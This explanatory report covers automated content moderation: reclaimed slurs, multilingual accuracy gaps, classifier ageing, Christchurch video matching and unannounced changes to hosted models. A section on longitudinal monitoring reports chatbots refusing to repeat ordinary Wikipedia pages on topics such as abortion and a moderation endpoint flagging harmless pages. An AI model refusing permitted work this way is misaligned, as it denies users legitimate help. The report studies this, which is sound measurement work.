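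A rise of 0.27 in F1 sounds like a large change in decisions, but the measure rewards leniency. With 59% of posts reclaimed, a system that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The added sentence lowered the model's average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), so the model became more permissive without getting much better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, both with the fuller prompt, were more accurate than the system that calls everything reclaimed.

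Another weakness of the prompt comparison is that only the fuller prompt included the instruction to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may have come from that instruction rather than from the definitions. Testing the short prompt with only that instruction added would separate the two effects.

### The identical-text argument

Some critics of automated review doubt that any system can succeed using text alone. Suppose a marsh dweller and an outsider both post "Typical mudfoot!", and the policy allows the first post but forbids the second. A system given only the text receives the same input twice, so if it treats the posts alike, it must get one wrong. More training or a different threshold can only change which one it gets wrong. Deciding at random would sometimes get both right, but it would get both wrong just as often.

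The argument can be made quantitative. For a text x, let q(x) be the share of its appearances that violate the policy. The best a text-only system can do is choose the more common answer for each text, so its lowest possible error rate is

minimum error = E[min(q(x), 1 − q(x))]

where E means the average over all posts. If 5% of the posts saying "Typical mudfoot!" are violating, leaving them all up is wrong 5% of the time. If half are violating, every text-only system is wrong half the time.

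The argument proves that some errors are unavoidable, but not that they are common. The figures from Dorn and colleagues suggest how high the error rate could be in an unfavourable case. If group members and outsiders posted each sentence equally often, the right decision would depend on who posted it for at least 67% of the sentences (82.4% minus 15.5%), and a text-only system would be wrong at least a third of the time. Real platforms rarely have such an even mix. On a forum for transgender people, nearly everyone using these words may be a member of the group, so a lenient system would make few mistakes. The same system could let through a great deal of abuse on a site for the general public. A platform can take this difference between sites into account without examining any individual.

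A platform can also avoid the problem by writing rules that depend only on wording, such as a ban on every use of a slur. Its software would then make fewer mistakes in applying the policy, but it would still remove a post by a tenant who quoted a landlord's slur.

### Supplying the missing facts

Defenders of automated review can reply that a platform does not have to judge text alone. It already holds the earlier messages in a conversation, which would be enough to interpret "Yes, all of them". It can also give the model details about the account, as Meta's sample prompt does.

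Meta says its newer AI systems recognise more cultural nuance, including in niche subcultures. It also reports that AI reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%, partly by analysing profile details and posting patterns. But in impersonation cases the profile is itself the main evidence. Meta reports no comparable result for slurs, where a profile may not show whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets.

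A model also has to use such facts correctly. Dorn and colleagues gave three language models information about whether each sentence's author belonged to the targeted group. Judging from their published rates, Llama 2 still flagged roughly three-quarters of the harmless sentences by members. Adding four worked examples with explanations to the prompt evidently helped much more than stating membership alone. The share fell to about a fifth, although the model then caught 78% of the harmful sentences instead of 92%.

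The models also made poor use of clues in the text. Some sentences showed that the author was a member, with phrases such as "some of us". GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless sentences of this kind when it was given no information about the author. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

Accounts differ on how well the newest systems handle context in practice. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays Guardian interviews in which Meta employees said the company's AI often misses nuance and removes posts it shouldn't. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people. Both claims could be true, because the average over all violations can improve while decisions about slurs get worse.

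### Guessing who is speaking

Giving the system the speaker's identity raises a more serious objection, because most accounts don't state the user's race, religion or sexuality. A system that made exceptions for members of a group would often have to guess who belongs from names, photos, friends or dialect, and such guesses are unreliable. In one collection of tweets that Sap and colleagues used, the correlation between a tweet's dialect score and its author's self-reported race was only 0.21. A system relying on dialect could deny the exception to a Black user who mostly writes standard English and grant it to a racist who imitates Black speech.

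Correct guesses about identity can also do harm, because a record that someone is probably gay is dangerous if a hostile government or relative obtains it. Using only what people say about themselves is less intrusive, but people must then disclose their identity to speak as freely as others in their group, and anyone can write a false bio.

Knowing the speaker's identity for certain wouldn't settle every case. The annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful even from a member, often because the author was using the slur against someone else. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found little agreement within each community about which members' posts a model should report (alphas of 0.17 to 0.20), so a platform that defers to "the community" must still decide whose reading to follow. For example, one reader took the phrase "a lemonade moment" in a b-word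 post as a reference to Beyoncé, and another took it as nonsense.

Chance and Chang suggest automating only the categories in which the speaker's identity doesn't matter and sending the rest to human reviewers. But a reviewer who sees only the sentence is missing the same facts the model lacks, so this helps only if the platform also shows the reviewer the conversation or lets the speaker explain.

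## Uneven performance across languages

To review a post accurately, a system also has to work well in the language of the post. A company that says its system supports Kiswahili may mean only that the system accepts Kiswahili text and returns a decision, not that it is as accurate in Kiswahili as in English.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's new guard model with three others on LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety test. Nemotron and Granite Guardian 3.3 had the same F1 score in English (0.713), but in Thai Nemotron scored 0.710 and Granite Guardian 0.526. A developer who compared only their English scores would miss the gap in Thai.

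A list of supported languages can also leave out some that the model handles just as well. Nemotron did slightly better in Vietnamese (0.719) and Russian (0.722) than in English, although Nvidia had not explicitly trained it on either.

### Tests on ordinary posts

The gaps between languages looked small in earlier tests. Multilingual HateCheck, from 2022, covers ten languages. Native-speaking experts wrote contrasting hateful and harmless examples for it, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains. On HateCheck's tests in six languages, Jigsaw's Perspective classifier had an average precision ranging from 89.6% in Arabic to 96.9% in French.

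Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, reported those scores alongside results for ordinary tweets. They drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages from all those posted on September 21, 2022, and had three annotators label each one. In the same six languages, Perspective's average precision on these tweets was between 10.1% and 37.7%.

With the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English, which has the most datasets and models, scored only 10.1%, about the same as Arabic, so the amount of training data can't explain the whole pattern. The mix of posts also matters, because models often mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

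Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, enlarged the random samples to 30,000 tweets per language and applied Twitter's hate speech policy at the time. The table shows the trained classifier that performed best in each language, which was Perspective in all eight. The last column divides its average precision by the share of tweets that are hateful, which is roughly what random guessing would score.

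| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision | Multiple of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 87 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 197 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | 49 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 57 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 32 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 4 |

Perspective failed most clearly in Turkish, where it did little better than guessing even though hateful tweets were more common than in most of the other languages. Jigsaw does not list Turkish as a supported language, but the software still returned scores. The Indonesian result is harder to interpret. Average precision was as low as in Arabic, but hateful tweets were so rare that Perspective beat guessing by about as much as it did in English. The Indonesian and Portuguese results also depend on fewer than 40 hateful tweets each, so another day's tweets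 could change them considerably.

Tonneau and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked it to label each tweet as hateful or not. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. The models they tested performed especially poorly in the non-European languages. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the gaps may have narrowed.

### Little text and few labels

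A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples for training, but it may have many speakers. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared four such languages in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. Maghrebi Arabic, the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, has about 100 million speakers. Kiswahili and Tamil have about 80 million each, and Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages, has about 10 million.

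*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists, most of whom build detection tools or language models for the same four languages. They said that companies short of training text had used Bible translations and colonial-era documents for Quechua, and that one had used an old dictionary for Arabic. Such material contains few of the insults that people now use online.

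Labeled data is even scarcer. Quechua researchers depend on volunteers, and even a small dataset can take months to build. Platforms hold huge numbers of relevant posts, but Meta, X and Reddit have restricted outsiders' access to them. Shahid and colleagues therefore argue that the scarcity results partly from business decisions. A former Meta employee told them that Meta's safety team prioritized the United States because companies like Meta earn most of their revenue in Western markets.

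Developers often train one model on many languages, so that what it learns from English helps with the others. But because a model has a fixed capacity, adding more languages can eventually make it worse at all of them, including English. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

### Words in the wrong pieces

Before a language model can process a post, software splits the text into tokens. Common methods choose the tokens by frequency. One of them, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times. If most of the text is English, common English words become single tokens, while words from languages that appear less often stay split into several tokens.

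Tokenisers built mainly on English cause the most trouble in languages that form long words from many meaningful parts. A linguist gave Shahid and colleagues the example of the Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", which combines *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). Such a tokeniser might split it into "rim", "an", "qak" and "uma". No piece in this hypothetical split means "speak", so what a model learns from one form of the verb helps it less with the others. The linguist reported significantly better results with a tokeniser that follows Quechua grammar.

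More fragments also require more computing. If a message takes three times as many tokens in Quechua as in Spanish, a model needs roughly three times as much computing to process it.

Older systems can also make errors because they reduce each word to a root. A Tamil researcher described software that shortened a word for nipples that is often used in sexual harassment to a root meaning "sprout", so the model ignored it. Large language models don't need this step, so this mistake should become rarer.

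### Dialects and mixed writing

A model that handles the standard form of a language well can still do badly on what people actually write. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Many Arabic speakers also write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals (Arabizi) or switch between Arabic and French within a sentence. Training data in formal Arabic contains little of this. Dialects of English cause similar errors, but there is plenty of English data for correcting them.

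Writing that mixes languages or scripts can cause an error even before a post is classified. Platforms use language-identification software to choose a model or reviewer, and this software often mistakes Tamil written in Latin letters for English. It also confuses Tamil-English mixtures with mixtures of English and languages related to Tamil, such as Kannada. The post may then go to the wrong model or to a reviewer who can't read it.

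Human reviewers face the same problem when a company treats a language as uniform. CDT found that Tunisian moderators might receive posts from the Gulf, and that most Kiswahili reviewers were Kenyan, although Tanzania has more speakers. If those reviewers' decisions become training labels, the model will reproduce their misunderstandings. Taking a majority vote doesn't help when most of the reviewers come from the wrong region.

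Few tests would reveal these errors. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text at all.

### Translation before classification

A platform without a good classifier for a language can translate posts into English and classify the translation. But the classifier can't recover what the translation loses, such as a pun, a coded insult or the difference between a slur and a neutral name. If the translation keeps the violating meaning in 85% of violating posts, and the English classifier catches 90% of those and none of the rest, recall is about 77% (0.85 × 0.90). Mistranslation can also make a harmless post look violating, which lowers precision.

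*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested how well models that handle both images and text detect hateful memes in several languages. It found that translating into English first reduced accuracy, and concluded that relying only on translation is risky. Even large models leaned towards Western norms, so reading the original text doesn't solve every problem.

Translation also affects human review. CDT found that moderators of Tamil content had to judge posts that software had translated into English, without being told the original language. They therefore couldn't know which kinds of translation error to suspect.

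### Rules and examples in English

Even reviewers who understand a language may have to apply policies that don't cover the abuse in it. Former Quechua moderators told CDT that their policies were in Spanish. Because some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, they broke no clear rule, and moderators left them up. Tamil users said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States didn't list caste as a protected characteristic.

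Classifiers learn cultural assumptions from their training labels. A Kiswahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that "dawg" is friendly in America but disrespectful in Kenya, and that "fat" can be a compliment in Africa. In the researcher's experience, the toxicity classifier Perspective scored both words by American standards.

With policy-as-prompt, a platform can close such a gap by adding caste to its written rules, if someone who knows about the problem has a say in the policy. CDT interviewed several people who shaped policies for these regions, and many of them didn't speak the languages.

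Local rules have drawbacks too. According to CDT's interviews, TikTok let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts by Tanzanians. It also removed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but not if it came from Tunisia. Following local norms in this way disadvantages people who want to challenge them. The rules are also hard to apply consistently, and moderators admitted they often forgot which interpretation belonged to which region.

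### Too few people to check the results

A company needs speakers of a language to label test posts, hear appeals and notice a model's errors. One interviewee told Shahid and colleagues that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated the effect of more recent staffing, using the reviewer numbers that X reported in 2023 for six of the eight languages. In their simulation, a model ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they had attracted, and reviewers worked down the list. The simulated reviews prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Perspective had ranked Spanish tweets comparatively well, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem in Spanish,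 and X would also have needed more reviewers.

A system that relies on volunteers can have the same problem. Community Notes, X's fact-checking program, publishes a user's note only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. The lower Greek rate was therefore due to too few people rating the notes, not to the publishing rule. Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate even after this adjustment.

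### Both kinds of error at once

A platform can be both too strict and too lenient in the same language. For a given model and language, changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed violations. But if a model ranks Arabic posts poorly, harmless posts are mixed with violating ones throughout the ranking, and any threshold will produce many errors of both kinds. *HateDay* found no language or country in which the best model had both precision and recall above 50%.

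Users in the Maghreb described both wrongful removals and failures to remove violating posts. In CDT's 2024 survey of 111 people, 41% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. About three-quarters had reported a post, and roughly half of those were dissatisfied with the response, often because the post stayed up. Some organised mass reporting to force removals, which can also take down accounts that broke no rules. The survey was small and measured people's experiences, so it doesn't provide error rates.

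CDT found that some Quechua speakers avoided restrictions on their Spanish posts by writing in Quechua instead, because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated.

#### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

Meta's record in Arabic is the best-known case. According to press reports, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that the company's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, a statistic York and McSherry call "jarring."

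The figure probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, since Meta can't plausibly have deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. Because terrorist content is rare, even a low false positive rate could produce that result. If one Arabic post in 10,000 were terrorist content and the system caught 70% of it, precision would fall to 23% if the system wrongly deleted about one harmless post in 4,300. The figure therefore doesn't show that the system was worse in Arabic than in English. Comparing the two would require the English figure and the prevalence of terrorist content in each language.

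A later review did compare two languages, Arabic and Hebrew. During fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in May 2021, users accused Meta of unfairly removing Palestinian posts. According to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025), its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, asked for an independent study of whether Meta had moderated both languages without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which analysed human and automated decisions in each language and interviewed users and staff.

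BSR's 2022 report found that Meta over-enforced its rules more in Arabic, relative to the number of users, and under-enforced them more in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A classifier for a language can therefore put its speakers at a disadvantage, because an inaccurate one removes harmless posts that would otherwise have stayed up. BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for others.

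Gan-El and Bar-Ad note in *Meta discriminated against Palestinians in May 2021 war, report finds* that Meta ordered the BSR review after complaints about both over- and under-enforcement in Arabic. BSR attributed some wrongful restrictions to how Meta interpreted its legal obligations rather than to language errors. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and part of another four, was still assessing six, and declined one.

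Twitter's data contain a similar pattern, although the evidence is weaker. After adjusting for account characteristics, Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter was about 12 percentage points more likely to suspend users who posted a non-hateful tweet in Arabic than those who posted one in English. Yet among people who tweeted in Arabic, it was no more likely to suspend those who had posted hate than those who had not. Spam may explain much of the first result, because many of the suspended users with non-hateful tweets looked like spammers, and the second result is based on few hateful tweets.

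### How an average hides a small language

Suppose a platform reports its results for two languages together. In this invented example, the large language accounts for 95% of violating posts.

| | Large language | Small language | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 8,550 | 150 | 8,700 |
| False alarms | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |
| Recall | 90% | 30% | 87% |
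| Precision | 90% | 25% | 86% |

In the small language, the system misses 70% of violations and three out of four flags are wrong, yet the combined figures look good. The language has so few speakers that even perfect performance in it would raise overall recall by only 3.5 percentage points. An engineer trying to raise the overall figure would achieve more by slightly improving performance in the large language.

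Even an average that gives each language equal weight can hide poor performance in one of them. If a system has 90% recall in 11 languages and 30% in a twelfth, the average is still 85%. Readers need the figure for each language, or at least for the worst one.

Singh and colleagues at Nvidia acknowledge that aggregate scores can hide failures in particular languages, and publish separate results for each language. On PolyGuard, another multilingual test, Nemotron's F1 for harmful prompts ranged from 0.846 in English to 0.781 in Thai. For chatbot answers, it ranged from 0.772 in English to 0.728 in Japanese. These modest gaps are good evidence that a small model can perform fairly evenly across 12 languages.

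Of the languages CDT studied, the evidence covers only Arabic, and the test doesn't report Arabic dialects separately. Nvidia also produced much of Nemotron's training data by labelling English examples and then translating them. A model trained this way may recognise an American threat translated into Thai but miss an insult that only Thai speakers use. If the test examples are also translations, the scores won't reflect this weakness.

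### Meta's 98%

In March 2026, Meta said that its newer AI systems could work in "languages spoken by 98% of people online". Its earlier systems had covered about 80 languages. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is a number of languages. Most people online may already have spoken one of the 80 largest languages. If so, Meta could have added many languages but relatively few people.

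The phrase "spoken by" could also overstate coverage. In a Peruvian town where everyone speaks Spanish and half the people also post in Quechua, a system that reads only Spanish covers a language spoken by 100% of residents but can't read the Quechua posts. Meta doesn't say whether it counted people this way. If about six billion people are online, the remaining 2% would be 120 million people.

The claim is plausible as a statement about which languages the systems accept, since large language models can process a great many, but it doesn't establish that the systems work equally well in all of them. Meta's announcement gives no results by language, and most of its examples concern scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, for which a copied logo or an unusual login is useful evidence in any country. Detecting hate speech and threats depends much more on the wording. Meta also says the systems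 adapt to regional slang and code words, which is the right ability to test, but it gives no figures for that either.

To show that its systems work equally well across languages, Meta would have to draw a random sample of posts in each language, including dialects and mixed writing. Speakers of the relevant dialect would label the posts under a policy that fits local forms of abuse, without seeing the system's verdicts. Meta could then publish recall and the false positive rate for each language at the thresholds it uses. Precision wouldn't allow a fair comparison, because the prevalence of violating content may differ between languages. Meta would also need to report how often the annotators agreed.

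This would take a lot of work. If 0.29% of posts broke the rules, which was the average share of hateful tweets in the 2026 Twitter audit, Meta would need to review about 34,500 random posts per language to find 100 violations. Even then, a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Meta could review fewer posts by sampling more heavily from those with high scores and correcting for this in the calculation, but it would still need some low-scoring posts to find out what the system misses.

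The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated review for each official EU language. The breakdown doesn't have to include Arabic, Turkish or Tamil, even though many people in the EU use them. The indicators may also be weak evidence of accuracy. *HateDay*, by Tonneau and colleagues, criticized platforms' transparency reports for omitting detailed performance measures or presenting them in ways that could mislead. For example, if a platform counts only the automated removals it reversed on appeal as errors, its review can look accurate in a language because few speakers appealed. That measure also leaves out violations the system missed.

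## What the systems miss as content and models change

Accuracy figures describe only the posts in the test, even when they are measured carefully for every language. Suppose a flood drives thousands of people out of a valley, and residents of the next town start calling them "puddles" as an insult. A classifier trained before the flood has seen the word only in harmless posts about rain, so it will probably allow a post that says "Another puddle at the school gate".

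Distribution shift is the gap between a system's training material and the material it now meets. If x is a post and y is its correct label, shift has occurred when

p_training(x, y) ≠ p_now(x, y)

where p(x, y) is how often each combination of post and label occurs. Since p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x), either factor can change. The mix of posts, p(x), changes when a flood fills the comments with a new topic. The right label for a given post, p(y | x), changes when a word acquires a new meaning or the platform rewrites a rule. When Meta began to allow more speech about immigration in January 2025, some of its old "violating" labels became wrong.

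News and slang cause much of the change in content. People also disguise content deliberately. If they know that a platform blocks a word or a file, they may alter it or use a code that insiders understand. Unlike slang, which changes whether or not anyone filters it, these disguises tend to change again after each update to the system, so a successful fix may not last.

New kinds of media can also make a detector less effective, even if the policy and the subject stay the same. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers on about 10,000 real-world and AI-generated pictures. Classifiers trained only on real-world images did worse on the generated ones, which more often showed unsafe subjects in an artistic style or combined several pictures in a grid. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) points out that AI-written text raises a similar problem for classifiers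 trained on human writing.

The mix of media can change within a year. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), that was 14% more than in 2024. IWF's full report (2026) puts the number of videos at 3,443, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 the year before. The number of still images must therefore have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. These counts include only what analysts found, but a detector designed for the still images of 2024 would have had to process very different material in 2025.

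### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019) gave the company's account of what its systems missed.

The video was viewed fewer than 200 times during the live broadcast, and no one reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook reviewed recently ended live videos faster only if someone reported them for suicide, and this report gave another reason. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, according to Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*. By then it had about 4,000 views.

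Hash matching could not recognise the original footage of the attack because no list contained it. Facebook's classifiers missed it too. Rosen explained that the classifiers needed thousands of examples of this kind of footage, which is rare, and that they also had to distinguish it from video games. If the software flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might overlook a real attack among them.

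Once Facebook had the video, matching worked much better. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after people posted them. It therefore stopped about 80% of detected copies before anyone could see them. The true share was lower if it missed other copies.

The copies came in more than 800 visually distinct variants. Some people edited the video to evade detection, but others simply filmed a television or recorded their screens. Each variant had about 1,900 copies on average, so adding one variant's hash could stop many uploads, but only after Facebook had found that variant. The company also matched soundtracks, which identified some copies whose pictures had changed too much to match.

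Facebook also changed how it applied its policy, banning the footage even in news reports and posts meant to raise awareness. Reviewers no longer had to judge why someone had shared it, but the ban applied to people condemning the attack too.

### How fast a classifier ages

New vocabulary can reduce a classifier's accuracy within months. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured this on 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected comments, they trained one classifier only on comments from before the test period and another on the same number of comments from the whole date range, excluding the test comments. The table shows F1 scores, apparently averaged over accepted and rejected comments.

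| Test month | Trained on earlier comments | Trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The clearest evidence is from March 2020, when COVID-19 dominated the news. The first classifier's F1 dropped sharply, while the second's rose slightly. Commenters used the word "corona" 3,019 times in March and April, but it never appeared in the first classifier's training data. The second classifier's performance had also declined by June, so the later comments may have been harder to classify for other reasons. However, only a third of its training data came from the test months, so it was also partly out of date.

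Developers often test a classifier on comments chosen at random from the same period as its training data, as in the last column. This overstates how well the classifier will do on future posts. Over all the test months, it scored 0.632 on the randomly chosen comments and 0.590 on later ones.

In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues trained classifiers on four-month blocks of comments and tested them on other blocks. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on later blocks but changed little on earlier ones, perhaps because news coverage keeps old topics and vocabulary while adding new ones.

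These classifiers relied on common words and word pairs, so a modern language model should handle new expressions better. But neural networks also perform worse as content changes. Justen and colleagues cite work in which Florio and colleagues trained BERT, an early neural language model, on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017. The model's F1 score fell by 0.227 over six months of tests starting in September 2018.

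A falling F1 can also exaggerate how much a model has aged. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on old associations, such as linking "gammon" with ham when the word has become a political insult.

But most of GPT-4o's apparent decline came from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample. Their share fell from about 50% to 29%, judging from the scores of a model that labelled everything harmless. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.63. Calculations from the published scores show that GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%.

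A second test provides better evidence that new words affect the models' verdicts. The researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. GPT-4o gave the two versions different verdicts in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Some of these changes may reflect the general sensitivity to wording that Weng and colleagues found in language models.

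### Keeping each detector current

Detectors go out of date in different ways, so they need different updates.

| Detector | What it tends to miss | Remedy | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash list | New files and heavily altered copies | Add hashes | Finding and confirming the first copy |
| Trained classifier | New words, and old words with new meanings | Label recent posts and retrain | Collecting labels, training and testing |
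| Search of an example bank | Posts unlike any stored example | Add recent examples | Noticing the trend and choosing examples |
| LLM with a written policy | Words and events from after its training date | Edit the policy or supply recent examples | Noticing the problem and testing the new input |

An LLM may work out that "puddle" is a new insult from "Send the puddles back to their valley", but "Another puddle at the school gate" has few clues. One sentence in the policy can supply the meaning, or software can retrieve background material for each post. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that gives an LLM relevant texts collected from minority communities, so that it can recognise insults outsiders might miss.

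Adding examples is often faster than retraining, as it was for TikTok's bank of risky videos. Retraining can still be worthwhile, since it may teach a classifier a pattern that no single example shows. Justen and colleagues suggest training regularly on recent posts and dropping old ones. A platform that does this should keep old examples of rare violations, because those violations may not appear in a recent sample.

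None of these updates can start until someone notices the problem. Where moderators rely on user reports, as Bluesky's mostly do, they may miss a coded insult because few readers understand it well enough to report it. If the platform then trains on reported posts, its next classifier won't learn to detect the insult either.

A change in harmful content may barely affect overall statistics, because a new insult may appear in only a tiny share of posts. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that monitors changes in harmful content and the risk of missed violations separately from changes in the whole stream. The system detected harmful shifts that the overall measure missed. Updating the classifier with a targeted set of difficult examples raised recall more than updating it with a random, balanced set.

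### When the hosted model changes

A platform can also get different decisions on the same posts under the same policy. If it rents a model from another company, the provider may change the model's weights, its safety rules or the software that runs it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can make these changes without changing the endpoint, the address where customers send requests.

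*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective and found that the number of prompts labelled toxic had nearly halved. The drop was even larger among the highest scores. About 25,000 of the full texts had scored at least 0.75 in 2020, but only 5,228 did in 2023. A site that removed everything at or above that threshold would have removed about a fifth as many of these texts. Some of the lower scores may have been corrections, but the site would still have needed to know about them.

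Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 endpoints from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of the answer. These values vary slightly even when a model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages from successive groups of 24 requests:

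S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two groups. The researchers counted a suspected change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The study found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A platform that rents such a model therefore can't assume it is getting a fixed version, though it could download the weights and run them itself.

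The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in software or hardware, or show whether any content decisions changed. But small changes in probability can matter near a threshold. Suppose a model gives a post a 0.65 probability of violating a policy, and the platform removes posts at 0.70. If an update raises the logit for "Yes" by 0.5 and leaves "No" unchanged, the probability rises to 0.75 and the platform removes the post.

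### Tracking refusals over time

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, October 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every week or two. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, and counts the refusals. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which classifies them directly.

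The chatbots' refusals changed without any announcement. GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages about Israel's global image on August 18 and 60% on September 1. GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20%. The researchers collected only about ten pages per topic, and the rise for abortion came from two pages.

Chance may explain part of the rise in refusals about abortion, because the system normally requests each page only once per round. When Dai and colleagues repeated one abortion-related request 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. It refused all 100 requests for another abortion page and none for a page about skilled workers. They conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased, but the repeated requests are only weak evidence for this because there was no similar set from before the rise to compare them with.

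These refusals are weak evidence of how platforms review posts. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia page is different from checking whether the page breaks a platform's policy. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text.

The moderation endpoint is more relevant, because developers use it to review content. In every complete run from late June to early September 2025, it flagged 89 or 90 of 3,774 entries (some pages counted under several topics). The older version, which OpenAI replaced in September 2024, had flagged only 12. The number of flags on these mostly harmless pages was therefore stable between updates but rose more than sevenfold when the model was replaced. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the current version's flags, including one for a page that described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

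### Testing an update

A platform can detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of posts under the same policy. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running LLM systems safely, measures the change between versions as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g is the outcome that a version chooses for post x. If the new version flags 60 of 10,000 posts that the old one passed, and passes 40 that the old one flagged, D is 1%. The total number of flags rises by only 20, so a platform that watched the total would miss most of the change. On a service with ten million similar posts a day, about 100,000 decisions would differ.

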